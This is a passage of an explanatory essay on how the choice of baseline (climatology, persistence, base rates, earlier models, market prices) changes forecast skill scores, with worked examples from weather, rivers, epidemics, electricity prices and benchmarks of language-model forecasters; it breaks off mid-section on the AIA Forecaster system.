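Climatology does not use current conditions. When a river is in flood, its average flow for the time of year is a poor forecast for tomorrow. Persistence, the forecast that the latest value will continue, is much better for tomorrow but poor for next month, when the flood will probably have passed.

### Short and long horizons

Suppose a quantity varies around a constant average with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$, between 0 and 1, be the correlation between today's value and the value on the target day. Three simple forecasts then have these expected squared errors:

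| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Climatology: the average | $\sigma^2$ |
| Persistence: today's value | $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ |
| Mix: $\rho$ times today's value plus $1-\rho$ times the average | $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$ |

Persistence beats climatology when $\rho$ is above 1/2, which usually happens at short horizons. The mix starts close to persistence and moves towards climatology as the horizon grows. The mix beats both whenever $\rho$ is strictly between 0 and 1, because $1-\rho^2=(1-\rho)(1+\rho)$ is smaller than both 1 and $2(1-\rho)$.

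Murphy (1992) complained in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that these results had had little effect on practice, although meteorologists had known them for more than 30 years. Most forecasters agreed that the baseline should be the most accurate naive forecast, yet they kept using climatology or persistence alone. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if forecasters switched to a linear combination of the two.

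A model's skill score can be much lower when the baseline combines persistence with the long-run average than when it uses either alone. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days and the correlation from one day to the next is 0.5. The chance of rain is then 65% after a wet day and 15% after a dry one. Always forecasting the average of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and so does persistence, which forecasts 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. The combined baseline forecasts 65% or 15% and scores 0.1575. A weather model that scores 0.15 has a skill score of 0.29 against either single baseline but only 0.05 against the combined one.

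This is the worst case, because the mix improves most on the better of the two baselines, by 25%, when they are equally good. At a correlation of 0.9, it improves on persistence by only 5%. Using the mix also requires estimating the correlation, so a short record may reduce its advantage.

The baseline can change the shape of a skill curve as well as its height. In the next example, the correlation is 0.8 after one day and shrinks by the same factor each day. The system's squared errors, as a share of the variance, are invented:

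| Days ahead | System's error | Skill against climatology | Skill against persistence | Skill against the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

With climatology as the baseline, the system's skill declines steadily and is nearly gone by day 10. Its skill relative to persistence doubles between day 1 and day 3 and then stays fairly level. The system therefore scores better at ten days than at one, even though its error has tripled, because the error of persistence has more than quadrupled. A curve drawn against persistence alone can mislead anyone who wants to know how far ahead a system is useful.

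At short horizons, persistence (the forecast that tomorrow will be like today) is harder to beat than a random forecast. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, argues that an expensive weather model should outperform persistence, but concedes that using this baseline can make weather models look worse.

### Giving persistence a spread

A plain persistence forecast is a single number, which puts it at a disadvantage when the score is probabilistic. The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. If the quantity is normally distributed, replacing a forecast of the mean with the correct distribution around that mean lowers the expected CRPS by 29%. A system could therefore get a skill score of 0.29 just by adding the correct spread to the baseline's own forecast.

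Epidemic forecasters avoid this by giving the baseline a range too. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes a baseline centred on the latest value, with a spread taken from past weekly changes. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, which forecasts West Nile virus, uses a version that treats rises and falls symmetrically, so the median stays at the latest value. It notes that forecasts from the historical distribution of cases have also been competitive for this disease, which is plausible because mosquitoes spread it and have a regular season.

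### Twenty-three baselines for European rivers

In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?* (2015), Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues tested 23 baselines for the European Flood Awareness System, which forecasts river flow across the continent. They first surveyed 120 papers on similar systems. Climatology was the baseline in 31% of them, persistence in 8%, and a simpler or existing model in 14%. Another 28% compared graphs by eye, and 19% compared methods with each other without an explicit baseline. Most evaluations used a single, arbitrarily chosen baseline.

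Some of the baselines use only river flows, such as the latest flow or a long-term average. The others feed a naive weather forecast into the flood system's own river model. The forecast may be, for example, that today's rain and temperature will continue, that no more rain will fall, or that the weather will repeat that of the same date in each of the past 20 years.

Pappenberger and colleagues computed each baseline's CRPS for daily forecasts from 2009 to 2012, one to ten days ahead. The lower the CRPS, the harder the baseline is to beat:

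| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Latest weather continues | Hardest to beat one day ahead |
| Weather from the past 20 years | Hardest to beat from day 3 |
| Latest flow continues | Hardest of the flow-only baselines up to day 3 |
| The last ten daily flows, as an ensemble | Hardest of the flow-only baselines after that |
| Long-term average flow | Easiest to beat at every horizon |

The hardest baseline to beat thus changed from persistence to weather climatology within three days. Flow climatology was weak throughout because it ignores the river's current state, whereas the weather baseline runs the river model from that state with typical weather. The flood system's operators had been using average flow in some of their own evaluations. Pappenberger and colleagues warn that a baseline so easily beaten produces "naïve skill".

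At short horizons, the latest flow was among the hardest baselines to beat while flows were rising, but it did relatively worse while they were falling. Five days ahead, the 20-year weather baseline was the hardest to beat in all three seasons. On a subset of the data, other scores gave much the same results as the CRPS.

Part of the weather baselines' advantage comes from the study's design. In most comparisons, the "observed" flow was the river model's output when run on the weather that had actually occurred, so errors in that model didn't count against the baselines that used it. The 20-year baseline also gave a spread of values, whereas most of the others gave single numbers. The study included only one forecasting system, so it couldn't test whether a new baseline changes the ranking of systems. It recommended routinely using three weather-driven baselines instead of looking for a single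 best one.

Average flow is still a common baseline elsewhere. Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026) point out in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics* that the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard measure of river models, is a skill score with average observed flow as its baseline, and that this creates strong spatial patterns in the results. A likely reason is that the flow of a river fed by melting snow is far from its average for most of the year. A model that reproduces only the seasonal pattern would look skilful there but not on a river with a steady flow.

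### Epidemics

Public health agencies collect forecasts from many teams in shared "hubs", so researchers can test the same forecasts against several baselines. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 paper, used ten baselines for influenza and COVID-19. These were probably the ten in epiforecasts' software package *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* (2025), which include repeating the latest value, averaging recent values, fitting a trend and using values from similar dates in earlier seasons.

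The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. An evaluator could therefore report that nearly all the models had skill or that hardly any did, without changing a single forecast. No baseline met all of the paper's criteria for a good one, and the well-calibrated baselines weren't necessarily accurate. (A long-run distribution of influenza admissions, for instance, could be calibrated over many years and still be much too wide in any given week.)

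Some baselines also produced substantially different rankings of the models. The likely cause is either missing forecasts or a method that averages ratios. Missing forecasts are common in hubs, and many hubs handle them by comparing models in pairs.

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, give enough detail to see how a baseline can matter so much. Thirteen teams made weekly forecasts from October to December 2020, as the second wave began. The study combined them by taking medians and also ran several simple baselines, one that repeated the latest value and one that extended the recent trend among them. It scored them all with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. The skill scores below follow from the published scores for Germany:

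| Target | Combined forecast | Latest value | Recent trend | Skill against latest value | Skill against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 135 | 263 | 134 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 216 | 510 | 246 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 8,094 | 12,998 | 10,522 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Cases, 2 weeks ahead | 25,017 | 25,543 | 26,195 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For deaths one week ahead, the combined forecast had about half the error of persistence, but extending the trend would have done as well. Persistence is a weak baseline in a growing epidemic because it predicts no further growth.

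A baseline that extends the recent trend does badly when the trend changes. Growth in German cases slowed in November, after a partial lockdown and a change in testing, and repeating the latest value was then slightly better than extending the trend for forecasts two weeks ahead. For Polish deaths at the same horizon, it was clearly better, scoring 529 against 702. Which baseline was harder to beat therefore depended on the country, the target and the horizon, and nobody could have been sure in October which it would be. With only ten weeks of forecasts, small differences could easily be luck.

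If the evaluator knows how a process works, a simple model of that process can be far harder to beat than climatology. In the simulated epidemics of Lee and colleagues, 19 of 24 language models beat a forecast based on the changes in other simulated epidemics, but only 7 beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations.

### Polymarket on influenza and measles

Simple models can also be used to test prediction markets, which are themselves a popular baseline. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, May 2026) evaluated Polymarket prices on two diseases.

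Traders in the measles markets bet on how many cases the United States would have reported by the end of a month. The baseline was an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past values and errors. It did better than the market on the Brier score, the log score and the CRPS in every month from January to April 2026, and its average log score was about 34% better. Traders had access to the same case counts the model used, as well as the news and anything else they could look up.

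The title is a little misleading for influenza, because the comparison was with expert models. Polymarket ran 16 weekly markets on the cumulative rate of hospital admissions. Its prices had an average Brier score of 0.154, summed over the possible ranges, and a log score of 0.243, where lower is better. This put the market at about the 17th percentile of the models submitted to FluSight, the forecasting hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FluSight's combined forecast was better than the market on all three scores.

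Dudley and Magdaleno then looked for the best weighted average of the market and the combined forecast. For the Brier and log scores, the best weight on the market was zero. For the CRPS it was 18%, which improved the score only from 1.885 to 1.873. They chose the weights on the same 16 events they scored, so the market would have received some weight if including it had improved the scores on those events. But 16 events in one season are too few to rule out a small contribution from the market.

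Traders made some elementary errors. A cumulative count can't fall, yet in the first influenza market they put 7.8% of the probability on values below the figure already published. That share was between 0.8% and 2.5% in the next three weeks. Trading was thin, at roughly \$15,000 to \$25,000 a week, compared with about \$3.7 billion for the 2024 US election, so these results provide little evidence about heavily traded markets.

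The timing of the comparison may have helped or hurt the market. Dudley and Magdaleno averaged the market's score over its whole life, and argue that this helped the market because late prices could reflect data that the other forecasters hadn't seen. But the average also includes early prices, which reflected less data than the other forecasts if the market opened well before those forecasts were due. In that case, the averaging may have hurt the market. Scoring the market's price when each rival forecast was made would settle this.

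### Electricity price spikes

*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) compares a single forecasting model with a simple baseline and with professional forecasts. The task was to predict when prices in Australia's main electricity market would jump above 600 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. A conventional machine-learning model produced the probabilities from 34 numerical inputs, including current prices, demand and the market operator's own forecasts for the next hour. In some versions, a small language model also read the operator's written notices, such as those about power-station outages, and turned them into extra inputs.

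The final test ran from 15 August to 17 October 2026. For spikes within the next hour, the numerical model had a Brier score of 0.000716. Its skill, and the scores of the baselines implied by it, were as follows:

| Baseline | Its Brier score | Skill of the numerical model |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology by region and hour | 0.000854 | +16.2% |
| Operator's five-minute price forecast, converted to a probability | 0.000777 | +7.8% |
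| Operator's half-hourly price forecast, converted to a probability | 0.000701 | −2.1% |
| Constant forecast at the actual rate of the test period | 0.000651 | −10% |

The 16% lead over climatology mostly reflects an unusually quiet season. A spike began within the hour after 0.99% of forecast times in the 2022 to 2024 data but only 0.065% in the test period, so forecasts based on historical rates were far too high. Lin and colleagues say the result shows only that climatology was a poor reference for the season. Every model they tested, including the operator's, did worse than a constant forecast at the actual rate, although that rate was known only in hindsight.

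The comparisons with the operator's forecasts were inconclusive. There were only five spikes, on three days, and the 90% interval for the 7.8% lead runs from −2.4% to 49.7%.

Adding the language model's reading of the notices changed the one-hour score by −0.09%. In this version the added component had shrunk to a single decision tree, so the forecasts with and without it were almost identical, and the result is weak evidence on whether the notices are useful.

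The data from 2022 to 2024, which contain 967 spikes, allow a finer comparison for spikes within 24 hours. Here the choice of baseline determines what the language model gets credit for:

| Baseline | Skill of the version with the language model |
|---|---|
| The numerical model | +2.07% |
| The numerical model with a similar adjustment but no text | +1.65% |
| The numerical model with notices read by fixed rules | +0.18% |

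The gain over the numerical model could come from the notices or from refitting the probabilities. The text-free adjustment removes some of the gain from refitting, though not necessarily all of it. Fixed rules that search the notices for set patterns achieve nearly the same gain as the language model. If the numerical model had been the only baseline, the 2% improvement would have seemed to require a language model.

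### An earlier model as the baseline

The numerical model in this study is what Pappenberger and colleagues call a "gain-based" baseline, which measures added value. Someone considering replacing their forecasting system needs to know how much better the new one is than the old one, and a comparison with climatology wouldn't show that. An earlier model is also a better indicator than a historical average of how hard the period was to forecast.

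The weakness of using an earlier model as the baseline is that both models may be bad. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) tries to improve existing epidemic models and reports a naive forecast's score alongside theirs. On 5,060 influenza forecasts, one of the original models had a weighted interval score of 30 (lower is better), compared with 22.3 for the naive forecast and 19.6 for a combination of many models. If an improved version of that original model scored 24, its skill score would be 0.20 against the original but −0.08 against the naive forecast.

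A series of such improvements can hide the problem for years. Suppose a model's error is 40% larger than climatology's and each of the next three versions reduces the error by 10%. The developers can truthfully report progress with every release, but the third new version's error is still about 2% larger than climatology's ($1.4\times0.9^3\approx1.02$).

Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025), in *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, observe that machine-learning studies of volatile financial and economic data mostly compare complex models only with other complex models. Omitting the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value, matters most for these data because that forecast is very hard to improve on when changes are nearly unpredictable.

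An earlier model can also be good at one task and poor at a closely related one. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared forecasting methods on 67 months of data from an online marketplace with 1,887 business customers. With the same data, horizon and period, the company's existing method ranked second of 19 at forecasting the market's total and 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers. A mediocre new model could therefore look like a failure or a clear success depending on which forecast the company asked for.

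An evaluator can unintentionally weaken an earlier model, for example by retraining it on less data. Lin and colleagues had notices for training only up to July 2024, so they trained a model combining text and numbers on data up to that date and, for a fair comparison, retrained the numerical model on the same period. On the final one-hour test, the combined model scored 0.000747 and the retrained numerical model 0.000763, an improvement of about 2%. But the original numerical model, trained on two more years of data, had scored 0.000716, so the combined model was about 4% worse than the model already available. The retrained baseline is appropriate for testing whether text helps when the training data are the same, but the original is the right baseline for deciding which model to use.

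An easy way to fix most of these problems is to score persistence or climatology on the same questions and report the result beside the earlier model's. Readers can then see how much the new model improves on the earlier one and whether it beats a simple baseline.

Sometimes an earlier model also serves as the truth against which new models are scored. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first version of the benchmark compared emulators, fast statistical models that imitate a full climate model, with simulations from the climate model they had learned from. If that parent model predicted 3 °C of warming where the real figure was 2.5 °C, an emulator that predicted 3 °C would get a perfect score and one that predicted 2.5 °C would lose points. That is reasonable when the purpose is imitation, but such a test can't show whether an emulator has improved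 on its parent's biases.

The new version also has to evaluate models that produce their own climates, so it scores them against observations, with the CRPS as the main measure. It reserves all observations after 2015 for testing. This gives physics-based and machine-learning models a common standard derived from neither, but the test record is short. Natural variability dominates a single decade, and the benchmark's target, regional climate in 2050, is still decades away. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the recent record as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's projections.

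## Twenty-four language models against several baselines

The November 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark built on simulated worlds, compares the same forecasts with more than a dozen baselines. The number of models that beat the baseline ranges from zero to all 24, depending on which baseline and questions are used.

### Three simulators and a thousand replays

Lee and colleagues used three simulators. Micropolis is an open-source release of the original SimCity, which they ran without a mayor while disasters struck at random. FreeCiv is a strategy game, which they ran with five computer-controlled civilizations. Starsim models an epidemic, in this case among 5,000 people. They ran each world to a certain point, wrote a text report on its state and history, and asked the models what would happen next. For example, they asked whether a monster would appear in the city within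 five years and how many people would catch the disease by day 40.

If the monster appears in 120 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability $q$ is about 12%. The scores include only the avoidable, or "excess", part of the error, so under the Brier score a forecast $f$ of 30% has an excess error of $(0.30-0.12)^2$, or 0.032. In an earlier version from June 2026, Lee and colleagues used only FreeCiv and scored each forecast against a single continuation.

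Squared errors hardly distinguish between forecasts of rare events. If $q$ is at most 5%, any forecast from 0 to 5% has an excess Brier score of 0.0025 or less. For these questions they used the excess log score in bits, with the sign reversed so that lower is better:

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{f}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-f}.$$

If $q$ is 1%, the penalty is 0.036 bits for a forecast of 5% and 0.26 bits for a forecast of 20%. For numerical questions, the models gave five percentiles, and the score was an approximate excess CRPS, divided by a fixed scale so that scores on populations and pollution levels could be averaged together.

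Using excess scores makes skill scores larger. On city questions where $q$ was between 5% and 95%, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an excess score of 0.043 and the main base rate had one of 0.071, which gives the model a skill score of 0.40. A constant 50% forecast had an excess score of 0.120 on these questions. Its ordinary Brier score is always 0.25, so the unavoidable noise must average 0.13. Adding that noise to the model's and the base rate's scores reduces the model's skill score to 0.14, although the two scores still differ by 0.0285.

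### Base rates, from coarse to fine

The main baseline for yes-or-no questions is the average $q$ of the same question at the same horizon in other worlds. It forecasts a monster in one city from the monster's frequency in 28 cases, the other 14 cities at two starting dates each. FreeCiv questions need looser matching because they name particular civilizations and thresholds. A question about whether a civilization's score will reach 180 is matched with others whose threshold is a similar multiple of the current value.

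Lee and colleagues also tried coarser rates and rates that use information about the answers. The table shows how many of the 24 models beat each baseline. "Mid-range" questions have a $q$ between 5% and 95%, and "rare" ones have a $q$ above 0 but no higher than 5%.

| Baseline | City, mid-range | City, rare | Game, mid-range | Game, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 50% for mid-range, 5% for rare | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
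| One rate for the whole simulator | 20 | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| One rate per question | 16 | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| One rate per question and horizon (the main baseline) | 17 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| The same, including the world being forecast | 12 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, using only questions from the same set | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each column, the forecasts are the same in every row, and the models' order does not change because every model is compared with the same baseline on the same questions. On the mid-range city questions, GPT-5.6 Sol is always first and Qwen3.5-Flash always last. A constant forecast of 50% would rank between the 23rd and 24th models, and the baseline in the last row would rank between the fifth and sixth.

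The constant is easy to beat on these questions because the true probabilities average only 28%. The main base rate does much better because it separates common disasters from uncommon ones. Including the city being forecast improves its score by 9%, from 0.071 to 0.065, although only two of the 30 cases then come from that city. This small change turns five wins into losses, because five models had scores between 0.066 and 0.072. One of them, GPT-5 Mini, had beaten the main base rate by only 0.0002, so counting wins can make a near tie look like a success.

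How broadly the evaluator defines "the same question" matters more for rare events in FreeCiv. If questions about completing at least one wonder share a rate with questions about completing at least three, the baseline's score worsens from 0.268 bits to 0.475, and 23 models beat it instead of 9. A single rate for the whole game does even worse, and every model beats it, because that rate must be near 50%, which is far too high for something that happens 2% of the time.

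### Baselines that use the selection of the questions

Two rows of the table use information that no forecaster had. Lee and colleagues sorted the questions into sets by their true probabilities, so knowing which set a question belongs to reveals part of the answer. The models didn't have this information, and most of their prompts mixed questions of different kinds.

Suppose a disaster is impossible in 20 cities and has a 40% chance in 8 others. Its base rate over all 28 is 11%. The mid-range set leaves out the 20 impossible cases, so a rate calculated within that set is 40%, which is exactly right for every remaining question. The full base rate would have an excess Brier score of 0.08 on those questions. A model that couldn't tell which cities were at risk could reasonably forecast 11% too, and it would then score worse than the within-set rate by the same 0.08.

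If $q$ is at most 5%, the excess loss of a constant 5% forecast is never more than 0.074 bits. It averaged 0.035 bits on the rare city questions, compared with 0.048 for the best model, GPT-5.5. But on the mid-range city questions, a constant 5% would have an excess Brier score of about 0.125, and 23 of the 24 models would beat it. So losing to 5% on the rare questions doesn't show that the models would have done better by answering 5% to every question.

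The models are weak at forecasting rare events. Their average forecasts for the rare city questions ranged from 5% to 30%, but the true average was 1.5%. The ordinary base rate is a better test of their skill than the constant, because it doesn't use the fact that the questions were selected for their low probabilities, and 16 of the models still beat it. A fair comparison with the constant would require telling the models that every probability in the set was at most 5%.

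In FreeCiv, the selection favours a constant 50%. Lee and colleagues drew equal numbers of mid-range questions from five bands of $q$, although most candidate questions lay near the ends of the range. They illustrate the effect with a toy model in which the report contains no information about $q$. The best forecast is then the average probability $\bar q$ over all candidates. If the evaluator selects questions so that $q$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that forecast has an expected score of

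$$\frac{1}{12}+\left(\bar q-\frac12\right)^2.$$

With $\bar q$ at 30%, the score is 0.123, while a constant 50% scores 0.083. The better-informed forecaster scores worse because the selection changed the average.

This doesn't fully explain the models' poor scores. When Lee and colleagues reweighted the questions to undo some of the selection, the constant's score worsened from 0.075 to 0.096, but it still beat every model. The main base rate, which draws on all the candidates and not just the selected ones, scored 0.074, compared with 0.103 for the best model. The models' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, while the base rate's had 0.47. But the base rate has a large advantage because it uses the results of seven other games that the models never saw. The models' loss to it shows that those games contained useful information, not necessarily that the models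 misread their reports.

Across all 1,100 yes-or-no questions about FreeCiv, including some near-certain ones, nine models beat a constant 50%, though still none beat the base rate. Changing the questions can also reorder the models, which changing the baseline cannot do. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks first on rare events in the game and 22nd on mid-range ones, while Gemini 3 Flash ranks 18th on rare events and first on mid-range ones. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on the rare events and badly on the others.

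### Baselines for numbers

For numerical questions, the main baseline is "climatological change". Lee and colleagues calculated how much the quantity changed in every replay of the other worlds, took the percentiles of those changes, and added them to the current value in the world being forecast. If the median change elsewhere is +3 and a civilization has 10 cities, the median forecast is 13. For city simulations, they scaled the changes to the size of the city. The persistence baseline puts all five percentiles at the latest value, or at zero for counts of future events.

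| Baseline | Models ahead: city | Models ahead: game | Models ahead: epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Climatological change | 11 | 0 | 19 |
| Epidemic equations | – | – | 7 |

In FreeCiv, all the models beat persistence but lose to climatological change, though both baselines look reasonable. Persistence does badly because civilizations grow quickly after the report ends and because it forecasts no conquests. The models also expected too little growth. At 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have done so at most 25% of the time. Climatological change takes typical growth from the other games, so it scored 0.070, far better than the best model's 0.402 (lower is better).

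The cities change more slowly, and persistence does better there, but it beats only one model. On average, climatological change scores about the same as the median model, but twenty models beat it three years ahead and only seven do ten years ahead. This baseline needs its size adjustment because some cities are far larger than others. All 24 models beat a version that uses the other cities' values instead of their changes.

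In the epidemic simulator, climatological change is a weak baseline because the four epidemics were at different stages. In the most contagious one, 3,994 of the 5,000 people had already caught the disease by day 20, which left few to infect. Its median number of new infections by day 40 was 865, while the medians for the other three were between 1,669 and 2,845. A forecast for this epidemic based on the other three was therefore bound to be much too high.

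The harder baseline comes from the standard equations for an epidemic in which people are susceptible, then infectious, then immune:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\frac{\beta SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{\beta SI}{N}-\frac{I}{10}.$$

Here $S$ and $I$ are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, $N$ is 5,000, and $\beta$ is six daily contacts times the chance of transmission per contact. People stay infectious for ten days on average. In the least contagious epidemic, 4,569 people were susceptible and 327 infectious on day 20, and $\beta$ was 0.18, so the equations start with about 54 new infections and 33 recoveries per day. Continuing the calculation to the target day gives the forecast.

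Only seven models beat this baseline, even though it gives a single number with no spread, which the CRPS penalises. Its number was within 12% of the true median on every question. The baseline used only information in the report, so most models could have done better on the epidemic questions with what they had. For those questions, this answers the objection that even a perfect reader might not reach an excess score of zero, because the true probabilities depend partly on details of the simulator's state that the reports omit. But there were only eight of these questions, and GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model that ranks in the middle of the panel overall, scored best on them.

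### Baselines that ignore a new fact

Some questions test how forecasts respond to new information. In FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues revealed a fact about turns 61 to 90, such as a civilization losing three cities, and asked the same question again. In the epidemics, they announced that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. The independence baseline does not use the new fact and repeats the base rate or climatological change.

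No model beat independence in FreeCiv, but all 23 models with complete answers beat it in the epidemics. The main reason is that the facts mattered less in FreeCiv, where a revealed fact moved the true probability by only 7 percentage points on average. A forecaster who knew the correct original probability but ignored the fact would have scored 0.015, better than independence at 0.064 and the best model at 0.089. The models lost mostly because their original forecasts were poor. When the fact moved the true probability by more than 5 points, they changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

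Vaccinating 90% of the population, by contrast, cut the median number of new infections by day 40 from 1,669 to 55 in the least contagious epidemic, so almost any adjustment for the vaccine improves a forecast. The independence baseline's score of 2.86 was also partly luck. The true distribution without the vaccine would have scored worse, at 5.37, because outcomes in the other epidemics happened to lie closer to the vaccinated results. Comparing each model with its own forecast from before the announcement is more informative, and 22 of the 23 models improved on that forecast.

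### How far the results generalise

Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, so the counts probably understate what the models can do. They tried the next higher setting with seven models on 200 mid-range FreeCiv questions. Five improved, but all seven still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. This suggests that a little more reasoning wouldn't change that, though the test didn't cover much longer reasoning or models that can run their own simulations.

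The format of the prompts may matter more. In a test with eight models and five cities, the average score on rare events was 0.241 bits with one question per prompt and 0.100 with fifty. The main base rate scored 0.124 across all 15 cities, so the format alone could determine whether a typical model appears to have skill. One cause of the difference was that GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65, a number from the example in the instructions, on about a quarter of the single-question prompts.

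The evaluation also used only 27 worlds. Replaying a world a thousand times gives precise probabilities for that world but doesn't make up for having so few. When Lee and colleagues split the worlds into random halves, the model rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.94. The number of models that beat a baseline could be less stable than the rankings, particularly in the epidemics, where climatological change is calculated from just three other worlds.

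The rankings partly agree with those based on real events. The combined score correlates at 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard of AI models and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses prediction-market questions, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Much of this agreement may reflect general ability, because the intervals for all three correlations include zero after adjusting for it. The type of question also matters. More capable models tended to do better on all nine sets of questions in the November version, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found the opposite on an earlier version, for quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly change course.

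At least one kind of error the models made in FreeCiv also occurs outside the simulators. On historical measles data from US states, Lee and colleagues found that case numbers 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time.

The win counts are less likely to carry over to real events than the rankings or the errors. A forecaster of real wars or elections doesn't have seven other histories that follow the same rules, each replayed a thousand times. Real base rates come from fewer and less similar cases, so a model that loses to the base rate in FreeCiv might still beat the best base rate available for a real event.

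## Market prices as the baseline

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on events such as elections and the weather. Each contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 70 cents, the market's implied probability is about 70%. This number is public, so an evaluator who uses it as the baseline is asking what a forecaster adds to it.

A market price can reflect all the simpler baselines, because traders can look up base rates, run their own models and read other people's forecasts. Some prices are very accurate. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) covers five years of Kalshi betting on daily high temperatures in seven American cities. After an hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast, and the market was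 more accurate in six of the seven cities. Other prices are poor, like those in the measles markets that were less accurate than a standard statistical model.

### Accuracy and added information

A forecast can add information to a market price without being more accurate than the price. *When Do Language Models Add Value* (2026) gives the example of a market at 70% and a language model at 55%. Even if the market is usually closer to the truth, the model's forecast may reflect information that the traders don't have.

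Suppose the price's avoidable error is 0.01, the model's is 0.02, and the two errors are unrelated. A forecast that puts two thirds of the weight on the price and one third on the model has an avoidable error of

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\times 0.01+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\times 0.02\approx 0.0067.$$

The model, though the less accurate forecaster, has removed a third of the price's avoidable error. Copying the price would get a better Brier score but would not help anyone who already has the price.

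*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price* (2026), a study of Italian football, criticises a common research design in which researchers confuse the two achievements. They feed bookmakers' odds to a model and then credit it for coming close to the bookmakers' accuracy. A model that only comes close has lost some of the information in the odds.

### Which day's price to use

A market price keeps changing until the event is over, so the closing price may reflect news that nobody had when the forecasters answered. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, July 2026) measured how much this matters. Fifteen language models, without searching the internet, gave probabilities for 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098, and the average of the models' forecasts scored 0.266, 2.7 times as high.

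But the models' knowledge ended at their training cutoffs, which ranged from March 2023 to August 2025. Douven therefore also looked up the price of each question at each model's cutoff. Here are five of the models, with the ratios to the closing price worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Training cutoff | Brier score | Score of the price at cutoff | Ratio to closing price | Ratio to price at cutoff |
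|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Aug 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.79 | 2.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Jul 2025 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 3.17 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Sep 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 3.35 | 1.61 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Jan 2025 | 0.377 | 0.143 | 3.85 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | Mar 2023 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 4.21 | 1.80 |

Matching the dates shrinks the market's advantage, especially over the older models, but doesn't remove it. Across all 15 models, the ratio ranges from 1.61 to 2.64 and averages 1.95.

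Using market prices as the baseline also changes the order of the models. Sonnet has the best Brier score of the 15 models and Mistral the worst, yet Mistral has the better ratio to the price at cutoff. This is because each model is compared with the price at its own cutoff, and a price from March 2023 is much easier to match than one from August 2025. The ratios are useful for checking whether a model's forecasts were as accurate as the traders' at its cutoff, but not for ranking the models.

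Even the matched comparison is imperfect. Of the 208 questions, 156 had resolved before Sonnet's cutoff, so Sonnet may have memorised some of the answers. It was right on 70% of those 156 questions and 44% of the others. The matching price for the 156 is in effect the closing price. For the four oldest models, about a quarter of the markets had no bets before the cutoff, so Douven used the opening price, which may reflect news from after the cutoff. Excluding these and similar cases gave ratios from 1.40 to 2.68, so the market still beat every model.

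All 15 models also scored worse than 0.25, so a constant forecast of 50% would have beaten them. The models had no search tools and little room to reason, so the study provides little evidence about systems built for forecasting.

### ForecastBench and AIA Forecaster

ForecastBench takes half its questions from forecasting platforms such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and includes the current price in some models' prompts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, looked back at 76 such questions from the benchmark's July 2024 round. The best model overall had seen the prices and scored 0.109 on these questions. Copying the prices would have scored 0.096. (A different model, which did worse on the full benchmark, also scored 0.096.)

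Alur and colleagues then tested their own system. Several copies of a language model search the news independently, a supervising model looks for further evidence where they disagree, and a final step moves the probability away from 50% to correct for excessive caution. On the questions from forecasting platforms, the results were:

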